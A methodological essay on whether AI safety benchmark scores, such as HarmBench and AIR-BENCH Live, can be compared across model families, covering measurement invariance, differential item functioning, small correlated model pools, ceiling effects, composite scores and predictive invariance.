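Model families mostly don't meet these assumptions. Psychometricians developed tests of invariance and DIF for exams taken by thousands of unrelated people, and the p-values are only right if the test-takers are roughly that numerous and unrelated. Some openly available families have thousands of fine-tuned versions, but most developers have a few dozen models at most, and these are closely related. With so few models, the tests can miss real differences between families, and because the models are related, chance differences can look real.

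### Few models and many items

The mathematics test that Briggs analysed had 31 items and 1,500 students, or about 48 students per item. HarmBench has 398 usable items and 81 language models, or about five items per model. A two-parameter model with one trait must estimate two properties for every item and a trait level for every language model, a total of 877 quantities, with only 81 answers to each item.

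Comparisons between developers rely on even fewer models. If 11 models pass an item 70% of the time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 97%. Stewart and colleagues compared only developers with at least eight models, which left OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe this minimum as pragmatic and do not claim that eight models are enough.

In a small pool, an item is also more likely to separate the strong models from the weak ones perfectly by chance, which inflates its estimated discrimination. With thousands of test-takers, at least one near the boundary would almost certainly be an exception. If nearly every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty becomes unreliable too and drifts towards minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that ordinary fits are usually unstable even with their pool of 192 models.

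### Related models count for less

Most significance tests treat each test-taker as a separate piece of evidence. Models from one developer are related, so a second one adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians use this formula for the number of independent test-takers that would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models in the family. The correlation r, averaged over all pairs of models in the family, measures how strongly two models tend to depart in the same direction from what their traits predict on an item. The family counts as n models if r is 0 and as one model if r is 1.

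There appears to be no published estimate of r for safety items, so this example assumes r = 0.5. The 21 OpenAI models then carry as much information as 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent models. Anthropic's 11 models carry as much as about 1.8. OpenAI's ten additional models therefore add only about 0.1 to the effective number, which cannot exceed 1 / r, or 2, however many models are tested.

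The next table shows the consequences for a test that compares how often the two groups pass an item. The last column gives the chance that this test, at the nominal 5% level, reports a difference when the developers' methods do not differ systematically.

| Correlation r | Effective number of OpenAI models | Effective number of Anthropic models | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 11 | 5% |
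| 0.1 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 48% |

These figures rely on a normal approximation, which is crude for such small effective sample sizes, but even a modest correlation clearly makes a difference between the groups much harder to detect. Suppose the average pass rate is 70% and the two groups differ by 35 percentage points. If the models are independent, the standard error is 17 points and the p-value is 0.04. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 47 points and the p-value is 0.46.

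One developer's models can really pass an item more often than another's, and the difference can still be a false alarm about the developers' methods. Suppose one developer's base model happened to learn to refuse a borderline prompt, the other's did not, and each passed its behavior on to all its descendants. The difference may matter to a buyer choosing among those descendants, but it could disappear or reverse if both developers trained new base models with the same methods. The correction therefore matters for claims about a developer's methods or its next model, which is usually what people mean by transfer to a family.

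If each developer has only one line of descent, we cannot tell from the data whether developers' models differ because of a lasting difference in methods or because of an accident of one training run.

Models from the same developer still differ from one another, though. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs among the 134 models with complete scores. A 40-item ability test did not distinguish 41 of these pairs on any benchmark, and 24 of the 41 pairs came from the same developer. Even these closely matched pairs typically disagreed on about 1,050 of 5,067 items. Some of that disagreement is noise, because a model can answer differently when an evaluator repeats the test. Two models can also disagree on a fifth of the items and still share a quirk on the rest.

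Counting different settings of one model as separate test-takers makes the problem worse. The multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, had 61 configurations of only 16 models. If one model's answers at four temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, the four configurations count as about 1.1 independent models.

### A pool without a population

A school test usually has a defined population, such as all 13-year-olds in a country, and the test developer can draw a random sample from it. A safety leaderboard instead covers the models that someone chose to run.

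The scale depends on the pool of models, because calibration typically sets the pool's average trait to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Suppose a model has a trait of 1.0, and the evaluator then adds many models whose owners removed their refusal training. If the average falls by 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 1.2, the model's trait becomes (1.0 + 0.5) / 1.2, or 1.25, although its behaviour has not changed. Comparisons within one pool remain valid, because the item parameters are rescaled along with the traits, but an evaluator must link the scales of two pools before comparing trait levels between them.

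The p-values are also harder to interpret, because they normally assume random sampling from a population, and nobody sampled these models at random. If a pool contains all of a developer's current models, an evaluator could reasonably treat it as the entire population and describe the difference between two such pools without a significance test. This reasoning doesn't justify applying a score to next year's models, because earlier models are not a random sample of later ones.

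Estimation methods also often assume that the trait is normally distributed. Language models may instead form clumps, such as one with extensive safety training and another with little. Suppose all the models have trait levels close to −1 or +1, and they pass an item 20% and 80% of the time respectively. A two-parameter curve through these points has a difficulty of 0 and predicts that a model with a trait of 0 will pass half the time. But a curve that jumps from 20% to 80% just above −1, or just below +1, would fit the data equally well. If a new family falls between the clumps, its true pass rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the calibration data cannot narrow that range.

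### What simulations show

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how much these departures matter. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three IRT models. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well each estimation method recovered them.

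The researchers compared four methods over 18,000 conditions. Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical approach, finds the item properties that make the observed answers most likely, averaging over an assumed distribution of the trait. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, and variational inference approximates the same result faster. The fourth method uses a neural network.

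The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle such benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable estimates of item properties and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Evaluators who test hundreds of safety prompts on a few dozen clustered models may therefore have no method that is both practical and reliable. The HarmBench audit, for example, used variational inference on 81 models, which makes its poor two-parameter fit less surprising.

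Jiang and colleagues treat the reliability of IRT for language models as dependent on sample size and diagnostic checks, and do not reject the method. An evaluator can apply their approach to a planned study by simulating the same number of models, with similar clumps, and checking whether the method recovers the differences between families built into the simulation.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that IRT recovers the true ranking of models when missing answers and uneven item difficulty make simple averages fail. One of its simulations has 12 language models and eight tasks, but it generated the answers from a two-parameter model and then fitted the same kind of model to them, so the fitted model was guaranteed to have the right form. Ranking models is also less demanding than testing for DIF, because errors in the estimated properties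 of individual items can cancel out in a ranking but directly affect a DIF test.

Preston Botter, a co-author of the HarmBench audit, lists eight open problems of this sort in a 2026 article, *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems*. Stewart and colleagues rely on three of them to explain the limits of their analysis. They cite Problem 2 to explain why they did not fit a separate IRT model to each developer. Nobody has established that an analyst working with small, dependent groups can estimate the items in each group, choose sound anchors and get the right margins of error. They also cite Problem 2 for the concern that matching models within each type of prompt can absorb real differences between developers.

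They reduce the judges' five-point grades to pass or fail, citing Problems 1 and 3. Keeping the grades would preserve more information, but it would add several thresholds per item, all estimated from the same 81 related models, and some grades might be given to few answers. Even if a statistical model with these thresholds predicted hidden answers well, the thresholds could still be wrong.

### Nothing to analyse at the ceiling

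A DIF test also needs enough failures to compare. Suppose 20 models from each of two families answer a prompt. Even if every failure comes from the same family, at least five models must fail for an exact test to reach the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for 398 items, at least 12 must fail. If the models pass 99% of the time, the expected number of failures among the 40 is 0.4.

Current models can have identical scores, which leaves nothing to compare. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), an updated version of AIR-BENCH 2024, tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts in four languages. The judge gave 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 1.00. If two models pass every item, their rows in the response matrix are identical, so item analysis can't show how they differ.

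These two scores measure moderation software rather than the models' own behaviour. The software ran in the API, the interface through which the evaluator reached the models, and blocked every prompt before either model received it. The models behind these filters could have very different tendencies to refuse, so a customer could learn little from the scores about using either model without its filter. The study also did not measure how many harmless requests the filters block.

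Harder prompts do not fix saturation for every model. *AIR-BENCH Live* rewrote the 2024 prompts to make them harder, and the score of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 0.81 on the old prompts to 0.62 on the new ones in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets because a filter blocked every prompt, so harder prompts could not change their scores.

The other 12 models ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so the benchmark still separates many models. But the highest-scoring of these, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 1.00 in 23 of the 43 risk groups for which the study gives scores. An evaluator could restrict a DIF analysis to older or weaker models, which fail more often, but the results would then describe models that fewer people are likely to choose.

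### Which family does a model belong to?

All these tests require a group label for every model, but common development practices can make it unclear which family a model belongs to. Some models are merges, which combine the weights of two or more existing models. Others are distilled, meaning a developer trained them on the outputs of another model, possibly from a different company. Third parties also fine-tune openly available models, sometimes removing the original developer's safety training.

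The choice of family label can change the result. Suppose family A passes an item 9 times out of 10 and family B passes it 5 times out of 10. Five more models have a family A base but were trained on a family B model's answers. If only one of the five passes, they lower the pass rate of whichever family they are assigned to.

| Treatment of the five mixed models | Family A passes | Family B passes | Gap |
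|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by base model | 10 of 15 (67%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 points |
| Grouped by the source of their training answers | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 50 points |
| Left out | 9 of 10 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 40 points |

The best grouping depends on the suspected cause. A copyright prompt depends on what the model memorised, much of which probably comes from the base model. The phrasing of a refusal probably owes more to later training, so the source of those training answers matters more. An analyst with enough mixed models could give each one two labels and estimate both effects at once:

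log-odds of passing = trait + easiness of the item + effect of the base model + effect of the training answers

A test can separate the effect of a model's base from the effect of training on another model's answers only if the combinations vary. If every model with a Llama base also learned from Llama's answers, the two effects are inseparable. A merged model may need more than one base label, and developers may not disclose which models' outputs they used for training.

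Random labelling errors usually make families look more alike. If two families have true pass rates of 90% and 50%, and a fifth of the models labelled as each family belong to the other, the measured rates will be 82% and 58%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. A finding of no difference is therefore weaker evidence when an analyst has assigned models to families only by searching for words in their names.

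A model's answers can help identify it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested 16 API endpoints on 500 items each and matched the new answers to earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and found two catalogue entries that appeared to use the same weights. An analyst could use such similarities to find hidden relationships between models and remove duplicates. But it would be circular to define families by these similarities and then test the same answers for family differences, because models that answer alike would be in the same family by design.

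### What statistical corrections can do

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used regularisation, which makes estimates from small pools more stable but does not add information about a family beyond what the data contain.

A hierarchical model goes further by estimating how large family differences usually are and pulling each item's estimate towards zero accordingly. In the worked Mantel-Haenszel example, the odds ratio was 3.6, which is 1.29 on the log scale with a standard error of about 0.76. Suppose the differences across all items have a standard deviation of 0.4. The model then keeps this fraction of the estimate:

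0.4² / (0.4² + 0.76²) = 0.22

The adjusted odds ratio is about 1.3. If the standard deviation were 1.0, the model would keep 63% of the estimate and the odds ratio would be about 2.3. Several hundred items are enough to estimate fairly well how large the differences between two particular groups of models tend to be. But estimating how much a developer's next base model will differ from its last one requires several base models from each developer.

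Reporting the uncertainty would also help. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) notes that a neural IRT method and its comparison methods gave only single best estimates. It adds margins of error to the neural method without retraining it, and checks them on held-out data. However, if those data come from models related to those used in calibration, the margins could pass the check and still be too narrow for a new family.

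The simulated thresholds in the HarmBench audit account for small groups and many items, but not for models that share a base model. In the simulations, the answers of two models from the same developer are related only through their traits. An analyst could add random quirks that all descendants of a base model share. This would raise the threshold, but the analyst would have to guess the size of the quirks unless the pool included descendants of many base models.

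Another option is to shuffle the developer labels among whole lines of descent and count how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. This doesn't require guessing how large the shared quirks are, but it needs enough separate lines. With two developers and three lines each, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. The most extreme assignment and its mirror image make up 10% of them, so the test can never reach the 5% level. With four lines each, there are 70 assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%. Few developers are likely to have four unrelated base models on the same safety leaderboard.

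Splitting the data by owner, as Zheng and Yang did, keeps one uploader's near-copies from appearing in both halves. Models from different owners may still share a base model, so splitting by base model is stricter.

### More answers or more models

Running each model several times is easier than finding new models, but it only reduces the noise in each model's answers, not the differences between models. Suppose 11 independent models have an average pass rate of 70% on an item, with a standard deviation of 30 points across models. The table gives the standard error of the average.

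| Models | Answers per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 13.8 points |
| 11 | 10 | 9.6 points |
| 11 | Unlimited | 9.0 points |
| 22 | 1 | 9.8 points |

Collecting ten answers per model helps about as much here as doubling the number of models, but collecting more than ten adds little. If the models are related, the lowest achievable standard error is above 9.0 points.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines pass/fail answers with probabilities and simulates five repeats of each. Some of its simulations vary the number of language models from 25 to 1,000, which can help separate the value of more answers from the value of more models. But the simulation draws every answer independently once the traits and item properties are set, so it leaves out the shared quirks that make models from the same family less informative.

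Larger public datasets would help too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish models' answers to each item, and uses the OpenEval archive to show what can be learned about items from such data. Pooling results from several evaluators would give more models per family if the evaluators used the same judges and test conditions. Pooling would not add lines of descent for a developer that has only one or two.

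### Training models to order

Researchers can also create copies of one base model that differ in only one part of their training, an experiment that isn't possible with people. The Norwegian study's comparison of ordinary and abliterated Qwen models was a simple version of this, but it covered only one family.

An experiment on family differences could start with four base models from different developers. Using the same set of harmful requests, the researcher would train some copies of each model to refuse flatly and others to decline by offering a harmless alternative. Five training runs for each combination of base model and style would give 40 models. If the judge marks down the second style, the two styles will have different pass rates even where human reviewers find that both withheld the same harmful content. Because the researcher assigned the styles, this would be causal evidence,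 which observational DIF studies cannot provide.

The experiment would still have only four independent base models, however many copies the researcher trained. The two styles of training might also produce different tendencies to refuse, so the researcher would need a measure of refusal that does not depend on the judge, such as the human reviews. Outside researchers would probably have to use small, openly available models, where a refusal style may have a different effect than in the largest commercial models. The results would show whether a particular training choice can bias a safety score, but not whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's scores have that bias, unless the companies disclosed how they train their models or ran the experiment themselves.

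## Must a score be invariant before families are compared?

Psychometricians disagree about whether every comparison requires an invariance test, and the answer depends largely on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator can report that one model fulfilled more of a set of harmful requests than another without assuming anything about latent traits. To conclude that the second model has a stronger tendency to refuse, the evaluator needs some evidence that the test works the same way for both. Few developers have enough unrelated models for a convincing invariance test, so requiring one for every comparison would rule out almost all comparisons of safety scores between developers.

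### The case for requiring invariance

If a test may work differently in two model families, a gap between their scores may not reflect a difference between the models. Many methodologists therefore hold that comparing group averages requires scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and intercepts. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, traces this rule from Vandenberg and Lance (2000) to Leitgöb and colleagues, and quotes the latter's claim that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". That claim is too strong, because invariance tests cannot detect a bias that affects every prompt alike.

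Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, argues that researchers should investigate invariance before they infer a difference in the trait from a difference in average scores, but that the test does not have to turn out invariant. Exact invariance requires a bias of exactly zero, which almost never occurs, so with enough test-takers a significance test would flag nearly every item. How much a bias matters depends on its size relative to the difference of interest. A two-point bias cannot explain a 20-point gap between two families' safety scores, but it could easily produce a one-point gap. Even a tiny bias can therefore mislead someone who asks only whether the families differ at all.

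Borsboom was commenting on five analyses of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning, in English and Spanish speakers. The five teams applied different DIF methods to the same data and agreed on only 9 of the 21 items, judging five unbiased and four biased. Yet the total score was almost unbiased, because items that favoured English speakers offset items that favoured Spanish speakers. Three of those four biased items were easier for English speakers and one for Spanish speakers, so deleting all four might have made the total less fair. Deleting every flagged prompt from a safety benchmark carries the same risk.

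The cause of a bias determines whether it also distorts comparisons within a group. One item asks patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", and the literal Spanish translation is easier to say. This raises Spanish speakers' scores relative to English speakers', but Spanish speakers can still be compared with one another. Another item asks which state the patient is in, and Borsboom suspects the answer depends partly on education. Education also varies among Spanish speakers, so this item can misrank people within the group too. Similarly, a stock disclaimer that a developer adds to all its models would distort comparisons with other developers' models but not the ranking of its own. Memorised text could distort both, since some of a developer's models will have memorised more than others.

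### The case against

The main critics work on surveys that compare values across countries. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the failure of invariance tests to the arithmetic of closed-ended scales, which have a fixed lowest and highest answer. They dispute the usual interpretation, that people in different countries understand the questions differently. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) support this argument with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration in *Against the Mainstream*, a reply to their critics.

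Such an effect can arise when safety prompts are scored pass/fail. If a family's models pass one prompt 90% of the time and another 98% of the time, the correlation between the two prompts cannot exceed 0.43, even if every model that fails the second also fails the first. In a family whose models pass each prompt half the time, the correlation can reach 1. A factor model fitted to these correlations could have different loadings in the two families even though both prompts measure the same tendency.

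This is a good objection to linear factor models but a weaker one to invariance itself. IRT curves flatten as the chance of passing approaches 0 or 1, so two items whose curves are the same in both families can correlate strongly in one family and weakly in the other. An analyst who uses IRT for pass/fail items avoids much of the problem.

The critics also point out that a score can predict other things well even when its items correlate weakly. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, a response published by Rudnev (2016), Welzel explains this by "compositional substitutability", meaning that similar totals can come from very different mixes of item scores. If the goal is only to count violations, the equal scores of the hypothetical families A and B are correct, even though they failed different kinds of prompt.

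Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), whom Bratt quotes, argue that an invariance test cannot replace the harder, non-statistical work of showing that a measure means the same thing in each group. They still consider the tests useful for understanding the data.

A difference between families also has a well-defined average, even if it varies from item to item. Suppose family A leads family B by 25 percentage points on one kind of prompt, ties on another and trails by 10 points on a third. With equal weights, A leads by 5 points on average. An evaluator can treat the variation between prompts as uncertainty and still compare the families. If the gaps on 100 prompts have a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing a different 100 prompts of the same kind would typically change the average gap by about 20 / √100, or 2 points.

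The usual remedy, partial invariance, lets a few prompts work differently across model families. With more than two families, though, the comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic might rest on one set of prompts and that of OpenAI with Google on another. Removing a prompt's influence can also remove something the test was meant to cover.

In a passage that Bratt quotes, Funder and Gardiner (2024) call the prohibitive tone of discussions about invariance "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They argue that researchers who collect data in several countries should not be worse off than those who avoid the issue by collecting data only on their own campus. A strict invariance rule for safety scores could similarly discourage research across model families if it made testing a single developer's models the easiest way to publish.

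Bratt tested how much adjusting for non-invariance matters in practice. He used answers about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 European countries over 11 survey rounds. Simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allowed some questions to work differently across countries. He concludes that averages can be enough to describe groups, depending on the data, but warns that their margins of error may be too narrow. The agreement between the averages and factor scores does not rule out a bias that affects every question alike, since both would contain it.

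These results may not carry over to model families. Welzel and his co-authors argue that averaging over many respondents cancels most measurement error, and Bratt's data include, on average, at least 1,200 people per country and round. The HarmBench audit included only 11 Anthropic models, and averaging does not remove quirks that a developer's models share.

### The reply, and where the two sides part

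Meuleman and colleagues responded in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that checking a score against related variables cannot replace an invariance test, because the check already assumes the score is comparable across groups.

A correlation between safety scores and an outside variable is more convincing evidence that the scores are valid when the variable does not share the scores' suspected bias. Suppose that developers with larger safety teams get higher scores. If larger teams also train their models to add disclaimers, and the judge rewards disclaimers, this correlation would appear even if all the models were equally safe. A better outside variable would be harmful answers that human reviewers identified without knowing the developer.

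The two sides differ partly on what a score is. Those who require invariance assume that an attribute exists independently of the test and causes the answers. For them, an item is flawed if two models with equal amounts of the attribute pass it at different rates. Many critics instead say the chosen items define the attribute, so a difference on one item is part of the result. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* objects that Welzel and his co-authors give too little theoretical reason for treating human values this way and overlook how hard it is to validate such a measure.

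The assumption of an independent attribute is plausible for refusal. Stewart and colleagues note that an identifiable training process produces a model's disposition to decline harmful requests, so this disposition could exist and cause the model's answers. The assumption is less plausible for a general "safety" score that covers weapons, social bias and copyright, because a developer can improve a model's behavior in one of these areas without changing it in the others.

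The sides also disagree about what to do when evidence of invariance is missing. A strict methodologist would withhold the comparison, while a critic would publish it and describe the uncertainty. Withholding makes sense for a scientific claim about which developer trains more cautious models, since that question can wait. It helps a buyer less, because the buyer has to choose a model anyway and, without the comparison, may rely on something worse, such as reputation.

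### Counting failures and inferring a tendency

"This model complied with 12% of these prompts" is a descriptive claim that requires an accurate judge and a record of test conditions, such as the model version, system prompt and number of attempts. It would still be true if the prompts measured ten unrelated traits.

Calling a model safer is a claim about untested prompts as well as tested ones. Stewart and colleagues divide this kind of inference into the data (which prompts the model passed), the claim (that models with higher scores refuse harmful requests more consistently) and the warrant that connects them. The warrant is that a single tendency to refuse drives the answers. If no single tendency does, the score can still be calculated, but it measures a blend of behaviours.

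The descriptive claim is often enough to reject a model. If human reviewers confirm that a model gave working instructions for a weapon, a buyer can rule it out without knowing whether the benchmark is fair to every family. Approving a model is harder, because passing 400 prompts does not show how it would respond to other prompts.

A buyer can sometimes close this gap without a latent trait by matching the test to the expected use. For example, a service might expect 90% of its harmful requests to be direct and 10% to come inside a story, with none for copyrighted text. In the earlier example, family A failed none of the 50 direct requests and 2 of the 30 stories, while family B failed 12 of the direct requests and 8 of the stories.

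| | Failure rate, direct requests | Failure rate, stories | Expected failure rate in this service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Family B | 24% | 26.7% | 24.3% |

The last column is 0.9 times the first rate plus 0.1 times the second. Although the families had the same total score, the buyer has a clear reason to prefer A. This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests of the same kind and that the models behave in use as they did in the test. It doesn't require the direct requests and the stories to measure the same trait, or A and B to share a latent scale.

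The Norwegian study *When No Benchmark Exists* shows how a careful descriptive comparison can inform a purchasing decision. It tested Borealis and Gemma models of matching sizes on 36 Norwegian scenarios, ten times each. At the largest size, Borealis had the higher average score and failed critically in 15.3% of conversations, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But in scenarios about language, its critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. A buyer concerned mainly with those scenarios might reasonably choose Gemma despite its lower overall score.

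Borealis was also far from safe by the study's own standard. Its largest model averaged 43.7 out of 100 and passed only 21.7% of the time, so the better of two candidates could still be unacceptable. The researchers present the results for expert review alongside local policy thresholds, not as clearance to deploy.

A developer can set a release rule in advance, for example that it won't release a model that violates the policy on more than 1% of an agreed set of prompts. Applying the rule requires only an accurate count. Whether the rule protects the public depends on how well the prompts represent the requests and attacks the model will face after release. An earlier model from the same family can help the developer judge this if the developer knows both how that model scored and what users later got it to do, but a developer releasing its first model has no such record.

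### Composite scores and scores that reflect one trait

A reflective score treats its items as symptoms of a single underlying attribute. A formative, or composite, score is built from its parts. Bratt's example is a survey that adds up the alcohol people drink. Someone who drinks a lot of beer may drink little wine, so the two amounts need not be correlated, but the total is still meaningful.

In another 2006 article, Borsboom points out that the items "cause" a composite only in the trivial sense that they determine the sum. A composite therefore cannot explain the answers. A strong tendency to refuse could explain why a model refuses a request, but a high total score could not.

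The two kinds of score need different evidence.

| | Reflective score | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Must the items correlate? | Yes, within each family | No |
| What should the evaluator show about the items? | That one trait explains the answers and the items work alike in each family | That they cover the intended hazards and have defensible weights |
| What can a higher score support? | A stronger tendency, such as the tendency to refuse | A better total under the chosen weights |

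Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, notes that the usual tests of model fit do not apply to composites, because they check for strong correlations between items. He considers formal comparability tests for composites somewhat self-contradictory, since they are modeled on the levels of invariance designed for reflective measures. An evaluator who calls a safety score a composite therefore avoids one demanding test but loses a standard way to find faulty items.

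The choice of weights can then change which model looks better. Suppose model X violates the policy on 2% of prompts about weapons and 10% of prompts about defamation, while model Y violates it on 6% and 4%. With equal weights, Y looks better, averaging 5% to X's 6%. If weapons count three times as much as defamation, X looks better, with 4% to Y's 5.5%. Both rankings are correct given their weights, so the evaluator has to justify the weights. HarmBench gives copyright a quarter of the weight because 100 of its 400 prompts concern it, but that share may not match a particular buyer's priorities.

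The parts of a composite score need not be correlated, but each must be comparable across groups. For example, a count of alcoholic drinks can combine beer and wine even if people who drink more of one don't drink more of the other. But if a glass of wine is twice as large in one country as in another, comparing the countries' totals is misleading. Similarly, a composite safety score is distorted if the judge misses more unsafe answers from one model family than from another.

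HarmBench measures several behaviours, so its published total is easier to defend as a composite than as a measure of one trait. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes. But such a ranking cannot show that one model is safer than another on a particular attribute, and many safety decisions depend on that comparison.

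### The same score and the same outcome

Many buyers care more about what a score predicts than about latent traits. A score has predictive invariance if test-takers with the same score have the same expected outcome regardless of group. For a safety score, the outcome might be the number of harmful answers per 10,000 conversations with users.

The usual way to check this comes from a 1968 article by the American psychologist Anne Cleary on college admissions tests. The analyst predicts the outcome from the score and checks whether a single line works for both groups:

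outcome = β0 + β1 × score + β2 × family + β3 × score × family

If β2 and β3 are both zero, the same prediction works for every family. If β3 is zero and β2 is 5 for family B, models from family B produce five more harmful answers per 10,000 conversations than models from family A with the same score. A single line fitted to both families would then make B look safer than it is. The equation resembles the logistic regression for DIF, but that method predicts one item of the test, whereas Cleary's predicts an outcome outside the test.

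A test that measures two groups equally well generally does not predict equally well for both. The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1995 that measurement invariance and predictive invariance can hold together only under restrictive conditions.

For example, suppose two families have 100 models each, and every model is either cautious, meaning it will be safe in use, or lax. In both families, cautious models pass the test 90% of the time and lax models pass it 30% of the time, so the test is perfectly invariant.

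| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious models | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious models that pass | 72 | 18 |
| Lax models that pass | 6 | 24 |
| Share of passing models that are cautious | 92% | 43% |
| Share of failing models that are cautious | 36% | 3% |

A pass is good evidence that a model from family A will be safe in use, but a model from family B that passes is more likely to be lax than one from A. The test works the same way for both families, and the predictions differ only because more of B's models are lax and a lax model can pass by luck.

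Changing the test for family B alone would not solve the problem. In A, 92% of passing models and 36% of failing models are cautious. For B to match those rates, at least 36 of its 100 models would have to be cautious, but only 20 are. Both kinds of invariance would hold if the families had equal shares of cautious models, or if the test made no errors.

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out how large the effect is for continuous scores, taking the latent trait itself as the outcome. If the test has scalar invariance and equal reliability in both groups, the expected traits of two people with the same score differ by:

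difference between the group averages × (1 − reliability)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in total scores that the trait explains. If two groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart and the reliability is 0.7, the expected traits at the same total score differ by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations. At a reliability of 0.9, the difference is only 0.05. Sočan tentatively regards anything below 0.2 as negligible, so the problem is often small when group differences are modest. If two families' averages are two standard deviations apart, however, the expected traits differ by 0.6 at a reliability of 0.7.

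The effect arises because part of every score is luck. Suppose two models each score 80%, one from a family that averages 90% and the other from a family that averages 60%. The first was probably unlucky and the second probably lucky, so we should expect the first to do better on a new test.

When reliability differs between groups, the gap in expected trait between people with the same score also depends on what that score is. Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire that had scalar invariance across education levels. More educated people had a higher average trait, but the questionnaire was slightly less reliable for them (0.788 against 0.840). Expected resilience was the same for both groups at a score of about 33 out of 40, and differed by more than 0.2 only at scores of 12 or below. Safety benchmarks may well be less reliable for a nearly saturated model family, because its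 scores differ little and chance accounts for more of the variation.

Millsap's result also means that a failed regression test does not prove that any item is biased. In the table, Cleary's method would find a difference between the families even though no item is biased and the judge may have made no errors. An evaluator who removed prompts until the predictions matched would damage a sound test. Conversely, predictions might match because an item bias happens to offset the difference between the families.

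Treating people with equal scores differently because of their group can be unfair or illegal, but a software buyer can reasonably treat a family's record as evidence about a new model. A cautious model from a family with a poor record will then look worse than it should. Testing that model on more prompts reduces this error, because its own score becomes more reliable and the family's average then gets less weight.

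### Measuring the outcome

A predictive test for model families needs an outcome from actual use, but the validation studies described so far mostly measure something else. *When No Benchmark Exists* leaves the deploying organisation to show that a score reflects real-world safety. HELM Safety's comparison of plain and attacked prompts measures behaviour under a second test. The scaffold experiments come closer to how people use models but still use benchmark questions.

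The outcome must also be comparable across families. If one developer counts only confirmed weapon instructions as incidents and another counts every complaint, the second developer's models will appear less safe at any given score. Meuleman and colleagues' objection to outside variables applies here too. A company that uses models from several developers could avoid some of this problem by sampling conversations from the same service and asking reviewers to label them without knowing which model answered.

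Serious failures may be too rare to compare in small samples. If models from two families give 10 and 15 harmful answers in 100,000 conversations each, the difference is 5, with a standard error of √(10 + 15), also 5. The data would be compatible with equal safety even if reviewers read all 200,000 conversations and made no mistakes. Less severe failures are more common and easier to compare, but a score that predicts them may not predict serious ones.

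Selection also makes the relationship between score and behaviour harder to see. Companies are unlikely to deploy models that score badly, so the available data would cover a narrow range of high scores. Within that range, chance and differences between services could hide a real link. An evaluator who found no correlation among deployed models would therefore have little evidence about whether the score could help rule out the worst models.

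## What should be checked before a score is applied to a new family?

The most useful check is to have people label a sample of the new family's answers and compare their labels with the judge's, because every use of a safety score relies on the judge's labels, even a simple count of harmful answers. A claim that one developer's models are more cautious than another's needs further checks, including a test on a family that was not used to build the score. Current benchmarks and guidelines seldom require these checks for each family.

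### Present practice

Kaiyom and colleagues chose HELM Safety's two judges because both did well on existing benchmarks and rarely failed to grade an answer. They do not report comparing the judges' grades with human labels for any developer's models. They did find that a judge can fail to grade answers more often for some models than for others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8% of the HarmBench answers from Databricks's DBRX model, mainly because Claude refused to assess harmful text.

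Leaving out ungraded answers would make the least safe models look safer. Suppose a model gives 600 unsafe answers out of 1,000 and the judge skips 272 of the unsafe ones. The measured unsafe rate falls from 60% to 328 / 728, or 45%.

AILuminate grades most systems against a reference score. To set it, Ghosh and colleagues take the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and use the worse of the two scores. A large commercial model's grade therefore depends partly on how the jury scores small open models, which may phrase their answers differently. MLCommons keeps the jury's members and voting rule secret so that developers can't get a perfect score by using the jury as a filter. This is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to measure the jury's errors on a new family.

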